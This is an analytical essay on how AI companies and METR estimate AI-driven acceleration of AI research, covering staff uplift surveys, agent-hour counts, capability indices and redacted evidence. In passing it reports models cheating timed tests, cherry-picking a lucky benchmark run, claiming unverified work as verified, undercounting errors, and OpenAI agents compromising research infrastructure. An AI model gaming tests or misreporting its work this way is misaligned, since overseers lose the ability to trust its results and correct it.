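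The human comparison also differs greatly between the tests. Anthropic compared its agents with two people who had a week on a fairly new problem with plenty of room for improvement. Epoch compared its agents with a method that had worked well enough to publish, in an area that many researchers had already searched. Most attempts to invent a training method fail and go unpublished. A human team given the same 3,000 chip-hours might also have reached only 15% of SDPO's gain, or nothing. Epoch would have to run several such teams to find out, which would be expensive but would make the 15% much easier to interpret.

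A third difference is between reaching a good result with less computing and reaching a better result. In TasteVal, the models' compute multipliers have been doubling every three months, but their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. Recent models mainly reach a good result with less computing. That is valuable to a company short of chips, and it is consistent with Anthropic's test of making a small training program run faster, where Claude went from a 3-fold speedup in May 2025 to a 52-fold one in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold, though Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the original program was. Epoch's test gives credit for results better than any already found, and progress on those has been slower.

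Tests like Anthropic's are the better guide to what an agent will do for a researcher who can state a goal, supply a reliable score and check the result. A company that wanted to replace the researcher would need agents that pass tests like those from Epoch and from Kirgis and colleagues. Those tests are hard to keep running because each new generation of models needs a human discovery too recent to be in its training data. GPT-6 Astra's training data, for example, already included SDPO.

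## What AI companies report about their own acceleration

Anthropic used to cite a model's failures on research tasks as evidence that it couldn't automate research. The company's automated tasks, such as making a small training program run faster, had marks for how well a skilled person would do in 4, 8 or 40 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document describing the new model's abilities and risks, that the model had passed every 4-hour and 8-hour mark and two of the three 40-hour marks. The model had also found new ways to cheat, such as moving work outside the part of the program that the test timed. In June, Anthropic still ran the tasks, but only to compare models and follow the trend. It didn't run them when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1.

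The company now relies on its staff's experience with each model, examples of the models' mistakes, and internal measures that it mostly keeps secret. OpenAI has published figures on how much its researchers use agents.

### Anthropic's staff surveys

Anthropic surveyed its staff in 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 were its most capable models. Staff reported using Claude in 60% of their work and being 50% more productive. If the work Claude helped with took 60% of their time before AI, Amdahl's law implies that they did it 2.25 times as fast with Claude, about the same as the coding speedup from the 80% agent.

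The surveys for individual models were small. Anthropic asked seven people about Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Claude Opus 4.5, it asked whether the model "could completely automate a junior ML researcher" (quoted by Chan, Padarath and colleagues). Anthropic would treat Opus 4.5 as below its threshold if most respondents said no and most put their uplift below 3. This rule was weak because staff do different kinds of work. If even a quarter of them thought the model could do a junior's job, there would be a good chance that it could do some juniors' jobs.

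Sixteen people answered the survey for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A reader of Redwood Research's post about Anthropic's uplift noted that their estimates of the productivity gain ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%. These gains correspond to uplifts of 1.3x to 8x, with a mean of 2.52x. If only one person answered 700%, excluding that answer would lower the mean uplift to 2.15x.

Anthropic used survey answers like these in its February risk report. In its May review, METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the risk of automated research. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and it disliked how Anthropic had framed them. Its earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no.

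The small sample matters more than the miscount. If all 16 people in a random sample say no, up to 17% of the whole staff could still say yes, at 95% confidence. With 15 people, the figure is 18%.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but would probably have disagreed if the risk report had been its only evidence. By May it also had its own test results for Opus 4.6, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any key field. Such evidence takes months to gather and is hard to get for a model that few people outside the company can use.

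Anthropic asked 18 people about the strengths and limitations of Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on the tools around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with respondents, as they had for the previous model, but it didn't do so this time. If a company follows up only with people who said yes, the follow-ups can lower the count but can't raise it.

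Anthropic later published an extended version of this survey in the system card for its next model. According to *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on that card, most respondents still didn't expect Mythos Preview to become a full replacement within three months. But they thought it would probably complete week-long tasks with a clear scope and gave it nearly even odds on ambiguous ones.

Anthropic also asked technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI. The geometric mean of their answers was about fourfold. In June, Anthropic described either the same poll or a very similar one, held in March with 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that their output with Mythos Preview was about four times what it would be without AI, "on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless".

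The averages of 2.52 for Opus 4.6 and 4 for Mythos Preview are not directly comparable, because the first is an ordinary mean and the second is a geometric mean, which is less sensitive to a few high answers. For two people who answer 1.3 and 8, the ordinary mean is 4.65 and the geometric mean is 3.2. The reader of Redwood's post who quoted the survey concluded from the two averages that Mythos Preview is 59% better for productivity than Opus 4.6, but a like-for-like comparison would show a bigger rise. The two groups of respondents may also have differed.

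### Is the fourfold figure believable?

Anthropic thinks the true uplift in March was somewhat lower than 4. It notes that many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition or possible biases, and that METR has found developers overestimating their gains from AI. Even so, Anthropic finds it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster than they could without AI.

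Anthropic asked about projects people would have worked on anyway, which was meant to exclude dashboards and other work done only because AI made it quick. But if respondents had taken this to mean their old tasks, an uplift of 4 would require AI to have sped up at least three-quarters of the job, even if it did that part instantly. That's a lot for staff who still choose experiments, interpret results and attend meetings.

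Converting the answer into hours also helps. Someone who works 40 hours a week and produces four times as much with AI would need 160 hours to do the same work without it, so AI is saving them 120 hours a week. People who answer "four times" may not realise they are claiming this. If they said instead that AI saved them 20 hours a week, the uplift would be only 1.5.

Greenblatt, at Redwood Research, made the most detailed criticism of the figure, in a post written before Anthropic published the poll's size or wording. Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that the uplift was about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone, and thought that well-informed Anthropic employees would put it closer to 1.5 than to 4. A true uplift of 4 would have shortened Greenblatt's median forecast for an AI that can do all of a company's coding from four years to about 1.3.

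Part of this gap could come from different definitions of uplift. Greenblatt's 1.55 is researcher uplift, while the 4 might be uplift on new tasks. For an engineer who splits the day evenly between documents and coding, an uplift of 4 on new tasks means coding goes seven times as fast, and the uplift in value is 2.65.

That is still well above 1.55. In that model, the definitions would explain the whole gap only if coding took up just 14% or so of the day and went about 22 times as fast. So a real disagreement remains, and Greenblatt is right that it should be possible to settle. Kwa's later central estimate of about 2.5, based on Anthropic's 8-fold increase in code, falls between the two.

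METR tested Mythos 5.1 before its release and sent its findings to Anthropic, which published them in the system card. METR suspected that the staff's answers about Mythos Preview were too high, though it hadn't examined the survey's methods or made its own estimate. It expected Mythos 5.1 to give a larger uplift than Mythos Preview.

### Four times the output, less than twice the progress

In the same system card that reported an uplift of about 4, Anthropic estimated that AI had made overall progress less than 2 times as fast. The two figures are consistent, since even by Greenblatt's rule an uplift of 4 makes overall progress at most 1.76 times as fast.

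The disagreement is over how much uplift would double progress. Anthropic's figure is about 40, and Greenblatt's is about 5. Anthropic's figure also implies a more precise estimate than "below 2". It requires a labour exponent of about 0.25, with which an uplift of 4 makes overall progress only 1.27 times as fast.

| Researcher uplift | Overall speedup, with Anthropic's estimate of 40 for a doubling | Overall speedup, with Greenblatt's rule |
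| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.55 (Greenblatt's guess, spring 2026) | 1.08 | 1.18 |
| 4 (Anthropic's staff, March 2026) | 1.27 | 1.76 |
| 12 (staff's informal reports, autumn 2026) | 1.57 | 2.95 |
| 40 | 2.00 | 5.40 |

Anthropic's uplift estimate and conversion imply a 1.27-fold speedup in AI progress in spring 2026, while Greenblatt's imply 1.18-fold. The results are similar because the differences between their uplift estimates and between their conversions nearly cancel. They would differ more at the uplift of about 12 that, Cotra mentions, staff now informally report. That uplift would more than double the pace of progress under Greenblatt's conversion but fall well short of doubling it under Anthropic's. Anthropic's safety threshold is a doubling, so the choice of conversion determines whether an uplift of 12 would cross it.

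Redwood Research's post suggests that Anthropic may have meant only that progress would double around the time its survey, which mostly captures people's impressions, reached 40. That would be reasonable to believe if the survey's results are inflated. But then nobody should treat the survey's 4 as researcher uplift, and Greenblatt wants Anthropic to clarify whether that is what it meant.

### Big claims that shrank

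In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, some people at Anthropic claimed that it had independently made a major research contribution. The company followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it first seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In others, reconstructing the full sequence of events made it harder to say who deserved the credit.

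Anthropic's checks are useful evidence because they concern particular pieces of research, and few companies publish anything like them. But as Anthropic admits, it checked only claims that AI had contributed. If a researcher gets the key idea from a brief mention in a model's output and forgets where it came from, there is no claim to check. The checks were therefore bound to lower the estimate of AI's contribution, and they can't show how much a fair sample would have lowered it.

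The company also publishes examples of its models falling short. In one, an employee asked Mythos Preview to make a program run faster. After it finished improving the program, the model reran the same code in around 160 more experiments to get a lucky measurement. It then recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, though its notes gave a stable median of about 7.58.

Anthropic drew its examples for Claude Mythos 5 from a sample of 886 everyday uses. Of the problems it illustrated, the most common was stating an unverified guess as fact, which the model did in 41 uses. In one case, an engineer asked the model to monitor a new software release. The model checked for only one kind of error and reported that the release looked healthy. After the engineers discovered the problem, it undercounted the errors by a factor of 20. In another 16 uses, the model said work was finished or verified when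 it wasn't.

Anthropic treats these examples as a significant reason to think the model can't replace its researchers. The examples support this conclusion, since a researcher who regularly reported untested work as tested would soon lose the job. But they are much weaker evidence about speed. If 41 of 886 uses contain an unverified guess, about 95% don't, and an engineer who knows this could still save a lot of time by using the model and checking the important claims. Anthropic didn't publish a similar count for its human staff.

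### A test built from old problems

Anthropic has also made a test, CoBench, from problems its engineers have solved. A model gets the company's code, logs, documents and internal messages as they stood at some past date, and has to find the root cause of a problem from that time. Another model then compares the answer with the cause the engineers found.

Anthropic believes that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85% on this test, and Mythos 5.1 scores below that. The test is much closer to real work than SWE-bench, because nobody has narrowed the problem down in advance. But it covers only diagnosis, and the engineers had already decided that each problem was worth investigating.

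Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on CoBench, a test made from Anthropic's own problems, although Anthropic's general impression was that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more useful for this kind of work. One possible reason for the lower score is that Mythos 5.1 ran shorter investigations on the test.

### What Anthropic says about its pace

Anthropic has become less confident that it is below the threshold. In April, its confidence was lower than for any earlier model. In its August risk report, Anthropic attributed its lower confidence to "early signs of potential acceleration" and the saturated tests. It repeated that assessment for Mythos 5.1, saying it had not observed a sustained doubling caused by AI.

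Anthropic bases its claim of "no sustained doubling" partly on internal measures of research acceleration. These were unpublished in June, and in August the company redacted many of them from the public version of its risk report, so an outsider can't tell whether research is 1.2 or 1.9 times as fast. Anthropic also warns that the measures lag behind events, so it would have trouble noticing a very recent acceleration.

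Anthropic adds that using its recent models internally has been "a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress". The rate could stay the same even if AI has greatly increased what researchers produce, because AI may be supplying the extra effort needed as ideas get harder to find. A company would then see high uplift in its surveys but little change in its pace.

### OpenAI's counts

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September, counts what the company's researchers and agents were doing, but doesn't estimate uplift or how much faster progress has become. It warns that some of these counts are easy to collect but hard to interpret, and that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as they do.

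The best-known figure is from OpenAI, whose research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported this as agents producing "more than three days of research output" for each day that people work, but OpenAI was measuring how long the agents ran, not how much they produced. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that 3.1 eight-hour workdays are 24.8 agent-hours, added up over all the agents running at once, including those that other agents started.

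OpenAI's agents ran for less time in total than they would have if every researcher had kept one agent running around the clock. One agent running nonstop for a week would log 168 hours, or 21 eight-hour workdays, which is 4.2 agent-workdays for each of a researcher's five workdays.

Running time is also a poor measure of how much work gets done. The engineer with the 80% agent delegates about 8.9 coding tasks a day. If the agent spends ten minutes on each, it runs for 1.5 hours, or 0.19 agent-workdays. If it spends two hours on each, perhaps because the project's tests are slow, it runs for 2.2 agent-workdays. The engineer's uplift is 1.5 in both cases, provided the engineer does something else while the agent runs.

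A typical researcher at OpenAI probably used much less than the average of 3.1 agent-workdays per workday. When OpenAI ranked researchers by agent usage, the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. If those figures are exact, the average must be at least $940 a day. If agents' running time follows the same pattern as spending, the median researcher used no more than about 2 agent-workdays per workday.

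Before June, all the agents together ran for fewer hours than the research staff worked, so the ratio of agent hours to staff hours at least tripled in about two and a half months. OpenAI's researchers clearly find agents worth using, though they don't pay for them themselves.

### More experiments, and more help needed

In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level since the company began tracking it in January 2025. This measure reflects research more closely than running time does. But OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown significantly since 2025, which would allow more experiments even without agents. The count also gives a quick check on a tiny model the same weight as a trial that decides what goes into the next release.

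The record number of experiments came in an unusual month. OpenAI had paused one kind of training on its latest models from 20 July after its agents compromised its research infrastructure. In August it restricted work on its new model, Astra, because of the model's possible hacking abilities. The computing power that Astra-class models used for this kind of training fell by a further 59% in a week. Researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. So the number of experiments can reach a record while researchers do less work on the company's most advanced model.

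OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into types of research work. Writing research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January, and technical help and the monitoring of training runs grew noticeably by August. High-level planning remained a minimal share. But OpenAI measured output in tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, and a decision about what to try next may need only a sentence. The agents could therefore influence planning more than their share of tokens suggests. OpenAI's statement that people set the priorities and judge the results is better evidence that people still do the planning.

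Agents seem to have made it easier for researchers to solve technical problems without asking colleagues. Researchers posted fewer questions in one of the main internal support channels, and as far as OpenAI knows, they didn't take them to another channel run by people. Several teams noticed fewer visitors to their office hours, and one stopped holding them. (Kahn reported that several teams had stopped.)

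OpenAI's automated research intern works under human direction, but the company's definition doesn't include a success rate or a limit on how much direction the system may need.

Agents still need quite a lot of human help. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. (Kahn describes these as tasks that took the *agents* four to eight hours, which is a different measure.) OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Failures are probably hardest to spot in those tasks, so the success rates may be too high for research as a whole.

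The need for human intervention matters more for whether an agent can replace a researcher than for how much it speeds one up. Suppose a task would take a researcher six hours without an agent. With one, the researcher spends 30 minutes on briefing and review and 15 minutes on a single intervention to put the agent back on course. The task speedup is 8, but the researcher is still needed. If the agent had spent a day on the wrong approach before anyone noticed, far more time could have been lost, but OpenAI's figure would be the same because there would still be only one intervention.

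Readers can't use OpenAI's 3.1 and Anthropic's 4 to judge which company has gained more from AI, because the first is a ratio of hours and the second is an estimate of output. OpenAI concludes only that its data fit the impression of many of its staff that agents are meaningfully speeding up research, and the data support that conclusion.

### Better questions for staff

For future surveys, METR recommends that Anthropic ask more people, frame the questions differently and offer finer-grained answer choices. It also wants the company to report other kinds of evidence, especially measures that would give earlier warning of faster progress.

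In Redwood Research's post, Greenblatt is most interested in answers from the smaller group of employees who follow AI forecasting and understand exactly what each kind of uplift means, even if they aren't a representative sample. Greenblatt also asks Anthropic to publish the exact question and how long people spent answering it, and to say so if the survey was low-effort. Ideally, an outside organisation would run the same survey at every company.

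Asking 130 people instead of 18 makes chance errors about 2.7 times smaller, but if everyone overestimates their gain by 50%, the average will be 50% too high however many people answer. Greenblatt's experts may also share a bias, since people who follow AI forecasting could have strong views about how large uplift should be. It would make sense to ask everyone about things they can observe, such as hours saved on a particular task, and ask the experts what those hours are worth to the company.

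Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest asking researchers how many hours a week AI saves them on each type of task, what percentage speedup they get, and how their daily work has changed. With the 80% agent, four one-hour coding tasks take 1.8 hours instead of 4, saving 2.2 hours a day on the old work. An engineer who reported that saving and also claimed to be four times as productive would need to explain the difference.

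### Records to check the answers against

Surveys are one of the 14 metrics that Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose. Several of the others would provide numbers that researchers currently have to guess when they model research speed.

| Record | What it would help to estimate | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How researchers divide their time | Time spent on coding, and on briefing and checking AI | Misses thinking away from the screen |
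| Faults in AI-produced work, and when somebody found them | How many failures reviewers miss, and what those cost | Some faults never come to light |
| Trials comparing people, AI, and people with AI | Task speedup on fixed research tasks | Depends heavily on the tasks and participants |
| Numbers of researchers and the spread of their performance | Whether AI replaces staff, and who gains most from it | Budgets and company plans also change staffing |

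Time use is probably the most valuable of these. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest software that uses AI to classify what is on a researcher's screen, with separate categories for directing an AI, reviewing its output and correcting its mistakes. This would replace the assumed 15 minutes of briefing and review with a measured figure. It would also show how much time researchers spend coding, which would narrow the range of uplifts that fit Anthropic's latest code figures.

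Companies can no longer record how their researchers divided their time before they had AI. They would have to reconstruct this from old calendars, code histories and people's memories, and the result could be quite wrong. Tracking how staff spend their time also raises privacy concerns.

The record of faults would address another objection to the surveys, that researchers may not know about mistakes in their work when they respond. A researcher who finishes four times as many experiments may not know that one in ten contains a mistake that a colleague will find later. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose that companies take random samples of code changes, analyses and monitoring logs, and record how well each one was reviewed, what was wrong with it and when the fault was found. Companies could then subtract the time spent on later repairs from the time saved. Such a record is harder to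 set up than a survey, partly because people can reasonably disagree about whether a piece of research contains a mistake.

Waiting for staff numbers to fall would be a poor way to tell whether AI has sped up a company's research. Until AI can do the whole job, it may make the remaining human work more valuable, so a company whose research has sped up a lot could well hire more researchers.

Companies have a stronger commercial reason to withhold some of this information than the rest. Chan, Padarath and colleagues rate records of faults and staffing as moderately to highly sensitive, and suggest that companies could share sensitive metrics only with auditors or governments. They rate survey results as having low sensitivity, so a company could publish its full questions and the spread of answers without revealing much to rivals.

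## Measuring the pace of progress and asking how much AI caused

A company can avoid the chain of conversions by measuring the pace of progress directly. It scores all its models on one scale, plots the scores against time, and checks whether the line has become steeper. Mistakes about review time, the value of code or the labour exponent don't affect this measurement. But an acceleration shows up only after the company has built several models at the faster pace, and the line would look the same whether the cause was AI, extra chips or successful hiring.

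Small speedups are also hard to detect. By the earlier estimates, giving every researcher the 80% agent would make overall progress 1.12 to 1.17 times as fast. Anthropic's models gained 13.6 points a year on its internal capability index until early 2026, so the agent would add only 1.6 to 2.3 points a year. Epoch AI can't score even a single model that precisely on its public index, where the uncertainty interval for GPT-4 is more than nine points wide.

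### One scale for many benchmarks

A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because it starts out too hard for every model and ends up too easy. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solve this by joining many benchmarks together. They assume that every model has one capability, C, and that every benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. Then

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

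A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. The slope sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. Ho and colleagues fitted all these numbers at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This lets them compare models that never took the same test, as long as enough other models link those tests.

With a slope of 1, the agent that passes 80% of its coding tasks is 1.39 units above the difficulty of that test. Going from 80% to 90% would take another 0.81 units, and going from 98% to 99% would take 0.70. A one-point gain near the top of a test can therefore reflect almost as much added capability as a ten-point gain lower on the scale. A few broken tasks can hide a one-point difference, so the index needs a steady supply of harder tests.

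The formula doesn't fix the size of a unit. If you doubled every capability and difficulty and halved every slope, the formula would predict the same scores. Ho and colleagues therefore gave one benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch's public index uses the same approach but sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Anthropic's version, AECI, adds hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models have results on both Epoch's tests and Anthropic's, so scores on the two indices aren't directly comparable.

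Ho and colleagues admit that one number can't capture everything about a model. Claude models do better than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tend to do the reverse. A company that shifts its effort towards what the index mostly tests will therefore gain points without its models getting better all round.

### Where to put the bend

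The simplest way to look for an acceleration is to fit two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. If scores rose by b points per year before the breakpoint and by b + c points per year after it, progress sped up by a factor of (b + c)/b.

Jaffe and Sherburn used the data to choose the breakpoint when they looked for a change in the trend of models' research taste. They tried every release date that left at least three models on each side, fitted separate lines before and after it, and kept the date at which the two lines improved most on the fit of a single line. They then repeated the search on 1,000 resampled versions of the data, so their intervals include uncertainty about when the change happened. An analyst who picks a date by eye and treats it as known will get intervals that are too narrow.

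When the newest model provides most of the evidence, the choice of breakpoint decides nearly everything. In April 2026, Anthropic calculated that Mythos Preview had raised the slope of its index by a factor of 1.86 or 4.28, depending on the breakpoint. It later put the model 5.8 points above the trend through Claude Opus 4.6, or about five months ahead of schedule. If the faster pace began six months before Mythos Preview, those 5.8 points imply an acceleration of about 1.85. If it began seven weeks before, they imply about 4.2. (Anthropic fitted its lines differently, but the arithmetic shows how the same score can give such different answers.)

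The apparent speedup may have been a one-time jump rather than a lasting change of pace. Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of models larger than Opus, and the increase in size could have caused such a jump. If progress then continued at 13.6 points a year, the year of the jump would look 1.4 times as fast as usual and the next year would look normal. Claude Opus 4.7, released after Mythos Preview, was only about one point above the old trend. In spring 2026, nobody outside the company could rule out a one-time jump.

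### Do the points have equal size?

Anyone who says that progress has doubled has to assume that a point near the top of the scale is worth the same as a point lower down, and benchmark scores can't establish this. Ho and colleagues found that METR's time horizon grows exponentially with their capability score. The best models gained about 0.55 points a year, which by their formula multiplies the horizon by 7.6. At that rate, a one-hour horizon would grow to 7.6 hours after one year and 58 hours after two. Progress would be equal in both years when measured by the capability score, but 7.6 times as large in the second year when measured in hours.

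The shape of the curve in Ho and colleagues' formula also affects the spacing. Another S-shaped curve could put the models in the same order with different gaps between them. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, suggests that indices like this may be biased towards straight lines, because people design new benchmarks in response to what models can do, and companies train models in response to benchmarks. If so, a real acceleration could look like steady progress.

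*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which compares the companies' policies, argues that a benchmark can measure how fast AI capabilities change without capturing their level. A test can leave out important skills and still register a change of pace, but only if its units stay the same size or change size in a known way. Training compute offers a partial solution. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that tripling it adds about 7 points on Epoch's index. If that holds at every level of capability, a point always represents the same proportional increase in effective compute.

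*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* recommends fixing the baseline to a set period, because a baseline that moves forward will include some of the acceleration it is used to measure. If the pace rises by 30% every year, progress is always 1.3 times as fast as in the previous year, but after three years it is 2.2 times as fast as at the start.

### Epoch's search for an acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tests for acceleration on four measures: Epoch's own index, METR's time horizon (on a logarithmic scale), an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark. For each measure, it compares eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date, rather than relying on a single breakpoint.

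Epoch fitted each curve to the early data and checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added another model to the data and repeated the test. This is a good way to choose between curves because a more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better but may forecast worse.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best forecasts came from separate lines for ordinary models and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models had a one-time jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. Several other accelerating curves forecast nearly as well, so Epoch couldn't determine a precise rate.

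WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies may not have trained their models for such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which would make any acceleration hard to detect. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

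Epoch links this acceleration to a change in how companies trained and ran their models in 2024, when AI agents were still too weak to do much research. So the pace of progress can at least double for reasons that have little to do with AI doing research.

### What METR did at Anthropic

METR had far more information when it investigated Anthropic in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the project from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR as saying that Anthropic also provided data on each stage of training and the compute it used, benchmark scores for unreleased models, its own analyses of AI speedup, and forecasts for a future model.

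Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received the unreleased models themselves, and that Anthropic could turn down individual requests. But Anthropic told METR when each model had become available to most of Anthropic's staff, so METR could put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. Chan and Huamani (2026) report for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

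Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3x or 3x.

The main published evidence is AECI. In METR's main analysis, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not uncertainty about which models to include. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The objection about unequal units is therefore a serious practical problem, because the scores are consistent with both a 10% acceleration and a near tripling.

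| Analysis of capability scores | Acceleration |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic, April 2026, with Mythos Preview as the newest model | 1.86 or 4.28 |
| Anthropic, before METR added the newest unreleased models | About 1.7 |
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay, a jump at Mythos and then a steeper slope | 1.63 |
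| dprkay, the same with a ten-week delay before the slope changes | 1.69 |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores indicated, in which case its later gains look too large and 1.4 is the better estimate. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case including those companies' models distorts the trend. METR also notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could exaggerate the change.

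The newest unreleased models make it less plausible that a one-time jump explains everything. Mowshowitz writes that with only the public models, one could still argue that Mythos was a step up and the pace was otherwise unchanged. dprkay, who had Claude redraw METR's chart in several ways, accepts that a jump can't explain everything but finds it hard to believe there was none, because Mythos Preview was so much better than Opus 4.7. A jump followed by a moderate acceleration fits the points quite well. dprkay's best guess is that Anthropic moved at about 1.5 times its old pace for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the old pace.

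### The evidence that METR couldn't publish

METR based its conclusion on more than AECI, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to disclose that it relied on redacted evidence, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR warns that much of this evidence was ambiguous, and that some of the redactions are hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

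Cotra points out that the missing material includes METR's reasons for thinking that AI now causes most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz says it includes METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR saw nothing that would obviously prevent a further acceleration over the next year, but readers have to take this largely on trust, more than METR would like.

According to METR, Anthropic made the redactions to protect confidential details that might help its rivals speed up. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research and that the size of the speedup is hard to determine. Naam calls it irresponsible to withhold the strongest evidence when Anthropic expects to reach a threshold soon at which AI doubles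 the company's pace.

Anthropic's reason is believable, since a list of what made its research faster would be useful to competitors. But that reason applies much less to some items, such as the growth rate of Anthropic's research staff, which would help outsiders judge METR's conclusion without showing another company how to train a model.

The redactions matter because the published numbers alone can't justify a large change of mind. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Somebody who expected 1.2, then saw an analysis where 1.1 and 2.9 fit about equally well, would have little reason to move to 2. Those who did move that far were mostly trusting METR's reading of evidence they hadn't seen and so couldn't check. That trust isn't unreasonable, because METR has a good record of reporting results that don't suit AI companies.

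### How much of it is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, but stresses that this estimate is subjective and very uncertain. It thinks other factors probably played a large role when progress first sped up in late 2025. Anthropic's own researchers had no consensus. One researcher quoted by METR favours an explanation that doesn't involve AI, which Anthropic redacted.

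If the acceleration is 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72 times as fast. With the same percentage but the all-developer acceleration of 1.4, AI alone makes progress 1.32 times as fast.

**Computing power.** METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. That leaves the compute used for experiments. In Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, the argument is that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips, because they now have more ideas to test. If AI makes researchers K times as productive and the company responds with K times the experiment compute, Greenblatt's rule gives

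software speedup = K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

On a logarithmic scale, the researchers' higher productivity accounts for 55% of this and the chips for 45%. Dividing METR's 80% in the same proportions attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to compute.

The split depends on how easily Anthropic can get more chips. In the same model, AI's share rises from 44% to 62% if the price of an extra chip doubles whenever the company doubles its experiment compute, because the company then buys far fewer extra chips. This assumes that the company values research in proportion to its speed. Only experiment compute beyond the old trend can explain a faster pace, since growth at the old rate would only have helped to maintain the earlier one.

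It also matters what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought the chips only because AI had made its researchers more productive, then without AI neither the 44% nor the 36% would have happened, and METR's 80% is a fair description. But being able to afford the chips gave Anthropic another reason to buy them. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI. Tadepalli's split is more useful for predicting what happens if chips run short. An acceleration that needs ever more compute is easier to slow by restricting compute, and Tadepalli favours regulation that does so.

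**Staff.** dprkay notes that two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring. One of them said it was probably the biggest factor. dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities grows 1.5- to 2-fold a year. By Greenblatt's rule, doubling the staff in a year makes software progress 1.46 times as fast, if nothing else changes. But hiring at the usual rate only offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so hiring could explain an acceleration only if Anthropic had begun to hire faster or to hire better people. METR reviewed the company's headcount data, and publishing the growth rates before and after October 2025 would do much to show whether hiring contributed.

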